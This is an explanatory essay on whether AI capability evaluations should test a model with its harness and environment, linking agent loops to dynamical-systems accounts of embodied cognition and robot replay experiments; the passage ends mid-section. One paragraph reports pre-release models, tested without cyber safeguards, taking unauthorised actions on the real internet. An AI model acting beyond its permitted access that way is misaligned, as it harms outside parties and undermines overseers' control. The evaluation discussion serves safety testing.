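# Must AI capability evaluations test the model together with its tools and environment?

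## What an evaluation can test: the model, the harness and the environment

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and applies a scoring rule to the output. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run capability evaluations to find out what a system can do, especially whether it can do things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Evaluations of early large language models usually asked one question and marked one answer. Longer formats, in which the system works through many steps, uses software tools and changes files or databases, have since become common, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic. The same model can look weak in one format and strong in the other, so a company or regulator that wants to know how dangerous the model is has to decide which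 result should count.

A language model takes in text and gives out text. Software first converts the input into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The model then assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one. The software adds that token to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during this process, and nothing carries over from one request to the next. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore classes models as "stateless text-in/text-out predictors". An answer can depend on something that happened ten minutes ago only if the text the model receives now describes it. That text is called the context, and the maximum length a model can accept is its context window.

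A model can write a command, but other software must run it. This software, the harness, also builds the model's context, keeps memory and decides when to stop. Many sources call it a scaffold. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Codex places instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the model's commands may write to, and the name of the current folder before the user's request. If the model requests a tool, Codex runs it, appends the result to the context and queries the model again. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another tool. Other harnesses add retries, continually updated plans, long-term memory or a step where a person must approve an action.

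The environment is whatever the model's actions change and its observations come from: files, networks, websites, users, other agents.

### One bug, tested two ways

Anthropic's guide includes an illustrative coding task in which a login system has a security flaw that lets people in when the password field is empty. A simple way to test whether a model can fix it is to paste the login function into a prompt, ask for a corrected version and mark the answer. In this test, the model sees one function out of perhaps hundreds and has one attempt.

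The evaluator could instead put the model in a harness with a terminal and a copy of the whole codebase. The model's first output might then be a request to list the files, and the harness would run the command and return the listing. Through the harness, the model then reads the login code, edits it and runs the tests. Suppose the test for an empty password passes, but a second test, for a missing password, fails with an error message. The harness adds the message to the context, and the model edits the file again. Both tests then pass, and the model outputs a message that the task is finished.

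The model's own first edit caused that error message. A different edit would have produced a different message, or none, and the rest of the run would have gone differently. The evaluator can mark both versions the same way, by also running both tests on the single written answer. The two versions differ in whether the model receives the results while it can still act on them.

A run with tools gives the evaluator more to grade. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which is the complete record of what the system did and wrote, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. In the guide's example for the login task, the evaluator checks the tests, the code quality, the security log and whether the agent read the relevant files before editing them.

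### Notation, and where to draw the lines

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of AI agents on medical tasks, write such a run as a short loop. In slightly simplified symbols, each step *t* consists of:

cₜ = C(sₜ)

aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ)

(oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ Step(· | sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the current state, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget. The function C builds the context cₜ from that state. The model's response distribution π then yields an action aₜ, and Step executes it, collects an observation oₜ and produces the next state. A separate rule determines from the state when to stop. The full sequence of observations and actions is the trajectory. The model supplies only the middle line. The harness supplies C and the stopping rule, and it shares Step with the environment. For example, the harness passes on the command to run the tests, and the code in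 the folder determines whether they pass.

Wang and colleagues compare harnesses on fixed tasks, so they can leave the environment inside Step. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of AI agents, separate it out. For any reported result, they argue, the thing under test is the configured system

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to the system. In the login example U is the engineer who asked for the repair and gave permission to edit the code. U matters most when the question is whether an action was legitimate. An agent could close the hole by disabling every account, and only U's instructions settle whether it was allowed to. For questions about ability the other three terms carry most of the weight, so "configured system" can mean one model with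 one harness in one environment, with the delegator's instructions held fixed.

The environment is easy to neglect because a well-run test uses a sealed copy of a real one. Zhu and Cai cite an August 2026 Anthropic report about pre-release models that the company deliberately evaluated without cyber safeguards. In some of these tests, an outside party's environment was connected to the internet, by mistake or by design, and the models took unauthorised actions on the real internet. The network setting changed what the configured system could do, even though the model's weights stayed the same.

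Sources define the model, the harness and the environment differently. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". Neither definition includes the environment. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) counts access to tools and safety filters as "environmental affordances", which places part of the harness in the environment. Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, versions of a model with access to different tools all count as the same "model". Two people can therefore have the same test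 in mind and still disagree about whether regulators should test "the model" or "the system".

### Three kinds of test

We can sort tests by what happens in the loop after the model responds. In a model-alone test, the evaluator asks the model fixed questions without tools and scores the answers, which have no further effect. In a replay test, the evaluator feeds an agent inputs recorded from an earlier run. The evaluator can score the action the model picks at each step, but the next state comes from the recording whatever the model picks. In a coupled test, the model's outputs change what it sees next.

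The login task can take any of these forms. In a model-alone test, the evaluator pastes in the function and marks the reply. In a replay test, the evaluator could take the log of another agent's repair, stop at each point and ask what the model would do next. Every model gets the same inputs, so the models can be compared directly. But a model that would have made a different first edit still receives the error message caused by the other agent's edit, so the test doesn't show how it would have handled the result of its own edit.

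Whether a test is coupled doesn't depend on how realistic it is. A customer-service test in which a second AI plays the customer is coupled, because the simulated customer reacts to what the agent writes. A recording from a real company's network is replay, however authentic, because it doesn't respond to the agent's actions. Zhu and Cai set out stages for testing robots and laboratory systems, and they group "recorded or simulated state" together as the first stage, before any trial on hardware. But results from a recording support different conclusions than results from a simulation that responds to the agent.

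Even a model-alone test has some harness. Someone has to write the prompt, choose a sampling rule and limit the answer's length, and each of these choices can change the score. The amount of harness varies between tests, and a model-alone test uses as little as the evaluator can manage.

### What a system can do, tends to do, and can be made to do

A capability is something a system can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. The EU Code uses this distinction to sort the sources of risk. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, lists offensive cyber skill and the ability to evade human oversight as capabilities, and lawlessness, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance as propensities. Measuring capabilities and propensities requires different statistics. If an agent repairs the login bug in 75% of attempts, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding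 at least once in three independent attempts, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who needs to get in only once. Its chance of succeeding all three times is about 42%, which is the relevant figure for a bank that has put the agent in charge of its logins.

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model can give. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the usual methods: better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, an agent scaffold, or several copies of the model criticising one another. UK AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. An evaluator who skips them risks underestimating what the model can do.

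Nearly everything on that list is part of the harness. The institute describes a scaffold as a way to unlock the model's latent abilities, so a higher score reveals more about the model. Wang and colleagues treat a score as a property of the model and harness together, so changing the harness changes what is being measured. Both descriptions fit the same experiment, and part of the disagreement is about what a capability is. The difference matters in practice when an evaluator has tried three harnesses and someone else builds a fourth that scores higher. On the institute's view, the evaluator would have underestimated the model, while on Wang and colleagues' view the fourth score would belong to a different system.

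### What "must" could mean

The claim that evaluations must test the model together with its tools and environment has at least three readings, and each needs different evidence.

The strongest version of the claim is that tests of the model alone are useless. Defending it would require showing that a model's answers to fixed questions carry no information about how it behaves in a harness. That would be surprising, because the same weights produce the output in both cases, and the bodies that write testing guidance do not assume that such answers are uninformative.

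A much weaker reading is that model-alone tests are incomplete. Xia and colleagues give the example of a car that uses an object-recognition model for parking. Evaluating the model does not establish that the car is safe, because the car also has to steer precisely and avoid obstacles. Few people would dispute this, but it settles little because every test leaves something out. NIST concedes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives", though it considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. Its guidance covers agent systems as well as bare language models, so the concession applies to coupled benchmarks too. The remaining question is how much a coupled test adds and whether that is worth the extra resources.

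The remaining reading is that model-alone tests mislead about particular risks. A test misleads when it leads a careful reader to believe something false, for instance that a model could not run a laboratory procedure because it answered questions about it badly, or that it could because it answered them well. There is some evidence of the second kind of error. Zhu and Cai report a 2025 *Nature Communications* study in which AI agents' skill at answering questions in the field did not reliably translate into competence at operating an atomic-force microscope. This reading has to be argued separately for each risk, because a model-alone test might reliably show whether a model knows how a toxin works but not whether it can take over a network.

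Coupled tests can also mislead. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that public leaderboards credit the model alone for scores that the model and harness produced together, and that the same model could rank above or below a competitor depending on the harness. A coupled score is hard to interpret without a description of the harness.

A configured system behaves differently from a bare model, but a coupled test may not be the only way to find out how. If evaluators could forecast an agent's success at the login task from a description of the harness and the model's scores when tested alone, they could often skip the coupled test. Much of the case for coupled testing depends on whether such forecasts work, which is an empirical question.

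### An older argument, and a present decision

Cognitive science has had a version of this dispute for decades. Some views hold that the body and its surroundings are part of the process of thinking, along with the brain. Van Duijn and colleagues connect these views to AI agents through an example from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which a notebook that someone reliably consults plays the same role as memory and so counts as part of that person's mind. A harness that stores and retrieves notes does something similar for a model with a limited context window. Randall Beer expressed the general idea mathematically by treating the agent and its environment as coupled dynamical systems, in which each affects how the other changes over time. If some behaviour belongs only to the coupled pair, studying the brain in isolation will miss it, and the worry about AI is that studying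 the model in isolation will do the same. The analogy is loose in at least one respect, because models and harnesses can be recombined far more freely than animals' brains and bodies. Wang and colleagues, for example, ran each of five models under each of five harnesses.

The answer affects decisions to release a model, because the developer releases the model but other people then choose much of the harness and environment. Companies that sign the EU Code commit to deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable, using criteria set in their own safety frameworks. Their evaluations must have external validity, meaning that the results can serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises one of the Code's appendices as also requiring signatories to match their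 elicitation to the abilities of likely misusers and to the model's expected use, for example in scaffolding and tools. Signatories therefore cannot rely on question-and-answer tests without tools when the expected use involves tools. It is much less settled how many harnesses they should try and how good these need to be. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations on the grounds that scaffolding design, sandbox configuration and agent reliability raise methodological questions of their own.

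Developers who test a model in an unrealistically easy environment, with no defenders on the network and extra access for the agent, may hold back a model that would have been safe to release. If they test with a poor harness, they may release a model that becomes dangerous once somebody builds a better harness, and they cannot recall the weights if they have published them.

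## The brain-body-environment argument and its mathematics

To predict what a model will do in a harness that nobody has built yet, a developer needs to know how far the behaviour of a whole follows from the behaviour of its parts. The dispute in cognitive science bears on this question, with nervous systems in place of models. For about fifty years, the dominant view in cognitive science was the computational one, that a system is intelligent to the extent that it can encode knowledge in symbols and manipulate them to solve problems. In *Dynamical systems and embedded cognition* (2014), the cognitive scientist Randall Beer traces a rival framework, centred on concrete action, that took its modern form between about 1985 and 1995.

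### What the body and its surroundings contribute

The biological case starts with movement. The Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein noted that a nervous system could not control walking just by sending commands, because it cannot predict the loads the surroundings will put on the limbs. Chiel, Ting and colleagues, in *The Brain in Its Body* (2009), add a difficulty that comes from the limbs themselves. In anatomically realistic models of a cat's hind leg, the force that a single muscle produces at the foot can change direction by as much as 180 degrees, depending on the turning forces at the other joints. The same nerve signal to the same muscle can therefore push the foot in opposite directions, and a researcher who recorded only the signal could not tell which way the foot was pushed.

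*The Brain Has a Body* (Chiel and Beer, 1997) makes the general argument that adaptive behaviour, meaning behaviour that suits an animal's circumstances, depends on how the nervous system, body and environment interact. Studies of this behaviour focus mostly on neurons and circuits, but the sense organs filter what reaches the nervous system, and the muscles and limbs filter what leaves it.

*The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2012) describes an extreme case with no nervous system, the passive dynamic walker. This pair of mechanical legs walks down a slope without motors, sensors or a processor. Gravity supplies the power, and the gait comes from the slope, the lengths of the leg segments, the distribution of mass and the shape of the feet. Engineers later added small motors to such machines so they could walk on level ground, and one of them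 used about as much mechanical energy per unit of weight and distance as a human does. Honda's humanoid robot Asimo, which plans and enforces the path of every joint, used roughly thirty times as much. However, Asimo can also climb stairs, while the passive walker works only on slopes of certain angles.

Insects coordinate their legs partly through the ground. When a standing insect pushes backwards with one leg, its body moves forward, which bends or stretches the joints of all the other legs on the ground. Sensors in those joints register the change, so each leg's local circuit receives information about the push without a central controller passing it on.

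A perceptual ability can depend on such a loop too. Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies*, cite experiments in which people wore a single light sensor on one hand. The sensor could only be on or off, and it produced a vibration in response to light. A single reading was not enough to determine the distance to a lamp, but participants could estimate it when they moved the arm along an arc and kept the sensor pointed at the light. During this movement, the elbow and shoulder angles changed together in a way that depended on the distance. An experimenter who held the arm still and presented flashes would not have found this ability.

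In *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer concludes from such cases that the proper unit of analysis for behaviour is the entire brain-body-environment system. This claim about how to do research goes further than the cases, which show only that the body and surroundings help produce the behaviour. Whether researchers must study the whole system at once depends on what they can work out from its parts, and the mathematics helps answer that question.

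### States, attractors and parameters

*A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction* (Beer, 1995) expresses the argument in dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time. A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a rule for how the state changes. The state is the list of numbers needed to work out what happens next. For a pendulum, these are its angle and speed. The pendulum's length also affects how it swings, but the swinging doesn't change the length, so the length is a parameter.

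An equilibrium point is a state that a system stays in once it is there. A pendulum has two, one hanging straight down and one balanced straight up. With friction, only the lower one is an attractor, a state or set of states that nearby trajectories approach. An attractor can also be a repeating pattern, called a limit cycle. The passive walker's gait is an example. After a small disturbance, the mechanics bring the walker back towards the same gait without sensors or active control. The slope is a parameter, and the gait disappears if the slope is wrong.

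Two systems are coupled when the way each one changes depends on the state of the other. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth, 2013) uses this definition to decide what belongs to a system. A signal that drives a neural network but does not depend on the network's activity is an external parameter, however strong its effect. If the network's activity also changes the signal, the signal is a variable inside a larger system. By this criterion, the recorded inputs in a replay test are external, because the model's outputs do not change them.

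### Two equations for one loop

We can write the agent and its environment as a pair of equations:

dA/dt = f(A, S(E))

dE/dt = g(E, M(A))

A is the agent's state and E is the environment's. The left-hand sides are the rates at which these states change. S stands for sensing and picks out the aspects of the environment that affect the agent. M stands for acting and picks out the aspects of the agent that affect the environment; in Zhu and Cai's formula, M stands for the model instead. The functions f and g are the rules by which the agent and the environment each change.

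*Predicting Adaptive Behavior in the Environment from Central Nervous System Dynamics* (Proekt, Wong and colleagues, 2008) describes how the sea slug *Aplysia* eats a long strip of seaweed. A would include the activity of the slug's feeding neurons, and E would include the position of the strip. S represents how contact between the seaweed and the mouth triggers each feeding cycle. M represents how the mouthparts then grasp the strip and pull some of it in, which changes what the mouth touches next.

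Neither equation can be solved alone, because the change in A depends on E and the change in E depends partly on A. Given the current values of A and E, the two equations together determine how both will change next. The trajectory and any attractors therefore lie in the joint set of states. Beer wrote in 1995 that the interaction of the two systems is "in general jointly responsible for the agent's behavior".

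Success also depends on the agent and environment together. In a 1995 paper, Beer treats an agent as well adapted to its environment if the trajectories of the coupled system satisfy a given constraint, such as an animal's energy reserves never running out. The same nervous system can meet that constraint where food is plentiful and fail where it is scarce, so examining the nervous system alone cannot establish that the animal is well adapted.

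The argument doesn't require time to be continuous. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) couples two machines that update in steps and arrives at the same kind of closed system, and Weinstein (2025), in *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, gives the step-by-step version that is standard in robotics:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(iₜ))

iₜ₊₁ = φ(iₜ, h(xₜ₊₁))

Here i is the agent's internal state and x is the outside state, which includes the position of the agent's body. The policy π maps the internal state to a command, f gives the result, h converts that result into a sensor reading, and φ updates the internal state. Wang and colleagues' loop for a language model has a similar form, with some randomness added.

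The boundary between agent and environment is partly a matter of choice. Buhrmann and colleagues give the body its own variable, between the nervous system and the environment, while the pair of equations above includes the body in S and M. They regard the division as conventional, as long as the same division is used throughout the analysis.

Buhrmann and colleagues also consider cutting the loop by deleting the rule that sets the agent's movements from its internal state, then varying the movements freely and recording what the sensors register. The resulting relation depends only on the body and the environment. It contains every combination of movement and sensation that an agent with that body could meet there, but it doesn't show which will occur. Predicting that requires closing the loop again and including the agent's responses.

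### A pair that grows from parts that decay

A small example makes the difference between the parts and the whole exact. Let the agent's state be a single number x, and the environment's a single number y. Left alone, each follows the same rule, where the prime marks a rate of change:

x′ = −x

y′ = −y

Each number shrinks at a rate equal to its current size. If x starts at 1, its value at time t is e⁻ᵗ, so at t = 2 it has fallen to 0.135. Zero is the only attractor of either part. Now couple them, with a number k for the strength of the link:

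x′ = −x + ky

y′ = −y + kx

Adding the two equations, and then subtracting the second from the first, gives

(x + y)′ = (−1 + k)(x + y)

(x − y)′ = (−1 − k)(x − y)

The sum and the difference of x and y change independently of each other, at rates −1 + k and −1 − k, which are the eigenvalues of the coupled system. When k is positive, the difference decays. The sum decays if k is less than 1, stays constant if k is 1 and grows if k is more than 1. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, then x(t) = ½(e^((k−1)t) + e^(−(k+1)t)), which gives the following values.

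| Link strength k | Rate of the sum | Rate of the difference | x at t = 2 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no link) | −1 | −1 | 0.135 | x falls to 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.209 | x falls to 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.509 | x settles at 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 3.70 | x grows without limit |

With k = 2, x first falls to about 0.88 because y is still too small to offset the decay. By t = 0.27, y has grown enough to reverse the fall, and from then on each number raises the other faster than either decays. At t = 2, x has reached 3.70, about 27 times the value it would have had alone.

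Reversing the sign of one link changes the behaviour again:

x′ = −x − ky

y′ = −y + kx

Now a positive x raises y, and a positive y lowers x. The eigenvalues become −1 ± ki, where i is the square root of −1, so the state circles around zero as it approaches it. With k = 2, x drops below zero at about t = 0.79, becomes positive again at about 2.36 and completes a full swing every 3.14 units of time. The swings fade quickly, with each peak about 4% of the one before, but x alone would never have crossed zero.

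No system with a single variable and a fixed rule can oscillate. To oscillate, the variable would have to pass through the same value both rising and falling, but the rule gives only one rate of change for each value. The oscillation needs two variables, so it cannot be a property of either part alone.

### Absent from the parts, but predictable from them

With k = 2, the combination is unsafe, but someone who watched x and y separately would see each settle to zero and might conclude otherwise. The embodied argument is correct in this sense, and the example doesn't need a complicated brain to show it.

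But we predicted that the pair would grow using only the rules for the two parts and the links between them, without running the pair. A behaviour can therefore appear only in the whole and still be predictable from the parts. Dotov gives an everyday example in *Putting reins on the brain. How the body and environment use it* (2014), borrowed from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. A traffic jam forces each driver to stop and start, yet the jam is only the movement of the cars. A car on an empty road can't be in a jam, but producing one takes only cars, drivers and a crowded road.

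Weinstein formalises the distinction. In this framework, a rule for a whole system is reducible if it splits into one rule for each part, with the parts allowed to share some variables. A rule is emergent if it can be built by applying reducible rules one after another. Weinstein proves that applying a reducible rule twice can give a rule that is not reducible. Suppose an agent's state a and an environment's state e affect each other only through a shared variable s, and at each step a becomes a + s, e becomes e + s, and s becomes a + e. This rule is reducible because a and e appear together only as separate contributions to s. After two steps, however, a has become 2a + s + e, which a rule that mentions only a and s cannot give. The two-step rule is therefore not reducible, but it is emergent because it is the one-step rule applied twice.

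Predicting how the pair will behave requires the right facts about each part, and some tests do not supply them. Watching x decay in isolation reveals its rate, −1, but not k. Holding y at 1 reveals k, because x then settles at that value. A tester who does this for both parts and knows how they connect can calculate that the pair will grow. The tester must therefore give each part inputs and record its responses, but does not need to connect the parts in a loop.

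Feeding in a recording can make it look as if a system dampens small disturbances when the live system amplifies them. Suppose we run the coupled pair with k = 2, record y, and then play that recording to a second copy of x that starts at 1.1 instead of 1. The extra 0.1 decays as it would in isolation, to 0.014 by t = 2. In a live pair that starts from the same point, the extra 0.1 raises y, which raises x in turn, and the difference grows to 0.37 by t = 2. The tester could still get the right answer by using the replay to work out how x responds to inputs and then solving the coupled equations.

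Real nervous systems are far harder to describe than the variables x and y. Proekt and colleagues accept that a nervous system can behave very differently when coupled to its environment than it does in isolation. They still built a working model of the slug's feeding by combining recordings of the isolated nervous system with a simulated environment. This strategy works only if the coupled system has parts that can be described separately.

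Predicting a new combination of agent and environment from its parts requires a description of each part that remains valid when the other changes. Weinstein objects that the standard robotics equations don't provide this, because the outside state x already depends on the agent's body. If the agent grows a limb, the set of possible outside states changes, and the old equations don't specify the new set. Moving the agent to another environment also requires a new sensor function h, which can't be derived from the old one, even though the agent's eye or camera works exactly as before. Weinstein's framework is meant to provide descriptions that remain valid, for example by giving the physics of an environment once and adding different bodies to it as additional forces.

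### Does the coupling have to be nonlinear?

Philosophers disagree about whether something outside the head can be part of a mind or can only influence one. Critics of the first view say its defenders confuse being coupled to a system with being a component of it, an error they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. Froese and colleagues quote a reply that this "is only a fallacy when the coupling is linear" and that a nonlinearly coupled agent and environment form a system that cannot be decomposed.

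A coupling is linear when doubling the input doubles its effect and the effects of separate inputs add up. The pair x and y is linearly coupled, and it decomposes into the sum x + y and the difference x − y, which evolve independently. Each of these mixes the agent and the environment in equal measure, and the growth occurs in the sum. Linear coupling therefore makes the mathematics easy but doesn't restore the boundary between agent and environment that the critics wanted to keep.

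Froese and colleagues wanted a property that the isolated part could not have, and chose chaos. In a chaotic system, the state stays bounded, but tiny differences in the starting state grow until the trajectories are unrelated. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a smooth system with two variables and a fixed rule cannot be chaotic. If a two-variable network becomes chaotic when coupled to a body and another agent, the chaos must come from the larger system. This argument is sound, but the oscillating pair already has a property that neither part can have alone, and its coupling is linear.

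Chaos is not a sure sign of mutual coupling either. Beer had earlier made a two-variable network chaotic by driving it with a regular external wave. Froese and colleagues point out that the network did not affect this wave, so by their own criterion the wave was not part of the system.

Nor does nonlinear coupling rule out prediction. Suppose the links in the growing pair level off, so that

x′ = −x + 2 tanh(y)

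y′ = −y + 2 tanh(x)

where tanh is a function that stays close to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 or −1 when it is large. The pair no longer grows for ever. If x + y starts out positive, both numbers settle at about 1.915, and if it starts out negative, both settle at about −1.915. The final state thus preserves a fact about the starting state, a simple form of memory that neither part has alone. The coupling is nonlinear, the behaviour exists only in the pair, and we can still calculate it from the two rules.

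Nonlinearity makes testing the parts harder. When y rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the signal that x receives nearly doubles, but when y rises from 2 to 4, the signal grows by less than 4%. A tester who tried only small inputs would predict growth without limit. Most nonlinear systems also have no simple formula for their behaviour, so researchers have to simulate them step by step, and in a chaotic system even a small error in the starting state eventually makes the forecast wrong. But the simulation is still calculated from the parts. Froese and colleagues wrote separate equations for the agents' bodies, the sound that travelled between them and the neural networks, then simulated all three together on a computer. Their result is strong evidence that a part's behaviour can change in kind inside a whole, but it gives no reason to think the change was unpredictable in principle.

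### When studying the parts is enough

The coupled equations apply to strong and weak links alike, and almost anything that changes over time can be written in their form. Beer, in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, concedes that the mathematics alone is "too weak to serve as a scientific theory of anything". A theory of behaviour also needs specific claims about brains, bodies and environments, which Beer develops by drawing on neuroscience, ecological psychology and artificial life, among other fields. These claims must include how strongly and how fast the pieces affect one another.

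Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described the favourable case in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible compared with the interactions inside them. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. Over the long run, the others affect it only through their aggregate state.

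Simon illustrated the idea with heat in a building whose outer walls are perfectly insulated. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has cubicles at 10 and 20 degrees, and an identical room next door has cubicles at 20 and 30. Heat passes quickly through the partitions, so the rooms soon even out at 15 and 25 degrees. It passes slowly through the thick wall, and much later both rooms reach 20. One can study each room separately while its cubicles even out. To predict the slower change between rooms, one also needs the other room's average temperature, but not the temperatures of its individual cubicles.

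The growing pair becomes nearly decomposable when k is small. With k = 0.05, x at t = 2 is 0.136, compared with 0.135 alone, so a study of x in isolation would be wrong by half a percent. A researcher can also study the agent separately if the environment changes much more slowly than the agent does, by treating the environment's state as a parameter, holding it fixed, and finding out what the agent does at each value. This works for the passive walker's slope as long as the hill gets steeper only gradually.

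Whether a link is weak enough to ignore depends on how fast the parts it joins decay. In the example, the threshold was k = 1 because each part decayed at a rate of 1. Suppose instead that each part decays at a rate of 0.04, which means it would take about 17 units of time to halve on its own. A link of 0.05, which hardly mattered before, now exceeds the decay rate, and the sum of the two numbers doubles roughly every 69 units of time. Similarly, when a language model runs in a loop, a link that makes little difference over a few steps can decide the outcome if errors or advantages fade more slowly than the loop renews them.

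## Experiments on coupled and isolated nervous systems

In a simulation, an experimenter can measure what a loop adds by running exactly the same controller inside the loop and outside it. The simplest comparison is with a controller that receives no input. The result is hard to interpret, because cutting the controller off removes both the input and the controller's influence over it, and either loss could explain a difference.

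In a replay, a copy of the controller receives the input recorded from a coupled robot. This removes only the controller's influence on that input. Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and Froese (2020) describe a precedent from developmental psychology in *Levels of Coupling in Dyadic Interaction*. Two-month-old infants and their mothers saw each other over a live video link. When the experimenters switched to a recording of the mother's earlier actions, the infants became upset and distracted.

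If a controller has no randomness and a copy starts in the same internal state as the original, the copy will respond to the replayed input exactly as the original did. A live run and a replay can differ only if the copy starts in a different state or noise makes them diverge. When they differ, the live robot's input still fits its state, because its earlier states helped produce that input, but the copy's input does not fit the copy's state. Replay experiments measure how much the controller's behavior depends on this fit.

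### A robot that chooses between two lights

Aguilera, Bedia and Barandiaran (2016), in *Extended Neural Metastability in an Embodied Model of Sensorimotor Coupling*, made the most detailed comparison of this kind. They simulated a two-wheeled robot whose controller has only three units. Each unit is an oscillator, and its state is its phase θ, the point it has reached in a repeating cycle. One oscillator receives signals from sensors for light A, another from sensors for light B, and the third drives the wheels. The phases follow the Kuramoto model, a standard description of oscillators that pull on one another:

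θᵢ′ = ωᵢ + Iᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the speed at which oscillator i cycles on its own, Iᵢ is its input from the sensors, and Kᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from oscillator j. These strengths change while the robot runs. Each oscillator has a preferred phase relative to the others, and its incoming connections keep changing as long as its phase is far from the preferred one.

An evolutionary algorithm set the remaining parameters over 500 generations, rewarding robots that approached a steady light and ignored a blinking one. The researchers then tested the best robot in a new setting, where it faced two steady, equally bright lights, with a new pair every 1,250 time steps. The robot would choose the same kind of light for several trials in a row and then switch to the other.

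The researchers compared this robot with its replay copy by reducing each moment to ten yes-or-no values. Three record whether each oscillator is ahead of the average phase, six record whether each connection is stronger than average, and one records which light the robot reached in that trial. The copy does not steer anything, so its last value apparently records which light the original robot reached.

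A metastable state is one that a system tends to stay in for a while. The researchers classified a state as metastable if it occurred more often than every state that differed from it in just one of the values. They counted the metastable states once using all ten values and once using only the nine that describe the controller. They also measured how far the frequencies of the states departed from Zipf's law, under which the most common state occurs twice as often as the second most common, three times as often as the third, and so on.

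| Measure | Coupled robot | Replay copy |
|---|---|---|
| Metastable states, controller and choice of light | 17.2 | 13.1 |
| Metastable states, controller only | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| Divergence from Zipf's law | 0.141 | 0.381 |

Aguilera, Bedia and Barandiaran conclude that the coupled robot has metastable states that belong to the brain, body and environment together and do not exist in the controller alone. The higher count for the whole system is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because adding the choice of light can itself create extra states. Suppose two controller states differ in one value and occur 6% and 4% of the time. Only the 6% state can count as metastable. But if the 6% state occurs only on trials that end at light A, and the 4% state only on trials that end at light B, then adding the choice of light makes them differ in two values, and both can count. The extra state reflects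 a correlation between the controller and the choice of light, which a recorded input can also produce. Adding the choice of light raised the count by 4.2 in the coupled robot and by about half as much, 2.1, in the copy, which has no loop. The controller-only counts avoid this problem and still differ by two states.

The divergence in the last row is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(s) log[P(s)/Q(s)], where P(s) is the observed frequency of state s and Q(s) is its frequency under Zipf's law. It is zero when the two distributions match. Some physicists treat a Zipf-like distribution as a sign of criticality, the border between ordered and disordered activity. Such a distribution is only suggestive, since word frequencies in ordinary text also roughly follow Zipf's law. The figures do show that the copy divided its time among its states differently from the coupled robot, although both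 received the same kind of input.

The effect is clearer in the changing connections. The researchers calculated how much information the controller's state at each moment carried about which light the robot would reach at the end of the sixth trial. In the coupled robot, the connections carried more and more of this information as the trials went on, as if they stored a developing habit. In the copy, the connections carried almost none, although the oscillators carried nearly as much as in the coupled robot. Part of this difference follows from the set-up, because the coupled robot's connections help steer it, while the copy's connections cannot change a choice already recorded. But the copy's connections could still have come to reflect the choice through the input, and they hardly did. In a language model, whose weights are fixed, the closest counterpart to these connections is the context.

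All the figures come from a single evolved robot. The researchers started it from 100 random states and found little variation between samples, so the counts are precise for this robot but do not show what another robot would do. The counts also depend on the coding. The two-level code increased the estimated number of dimensions in the data by only 1.32%, and finer codes matched the data as closely only with seven or more levels. However, when the researchers allowed neighbouring states to differ in more than one value, they found no metastable states.

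### A controller simple enough to solve

The same group had earlier compared the three conditions, coupled, replay and no input, in a controller with a single variable. Aguilera, Bedia and colleagues (2013), in *The situated HKB model*, used an equation that Haken, Kelso and Bunz had introduced in 1985 to describe how people coordinate the movements of their two hands. It follows the difference in phase, φ, between two oscillators:

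φ′ = 1 + I − 5 sin φ − 2 sin 2φ

The input I is the sensor's sensitivity s multiplied by the rate at which a stimulus, such as light, gets stronger as the robot moves. The value of φ sets the speeds of two wheels. The robot's task is to reach the place where the stimulus is strongest.

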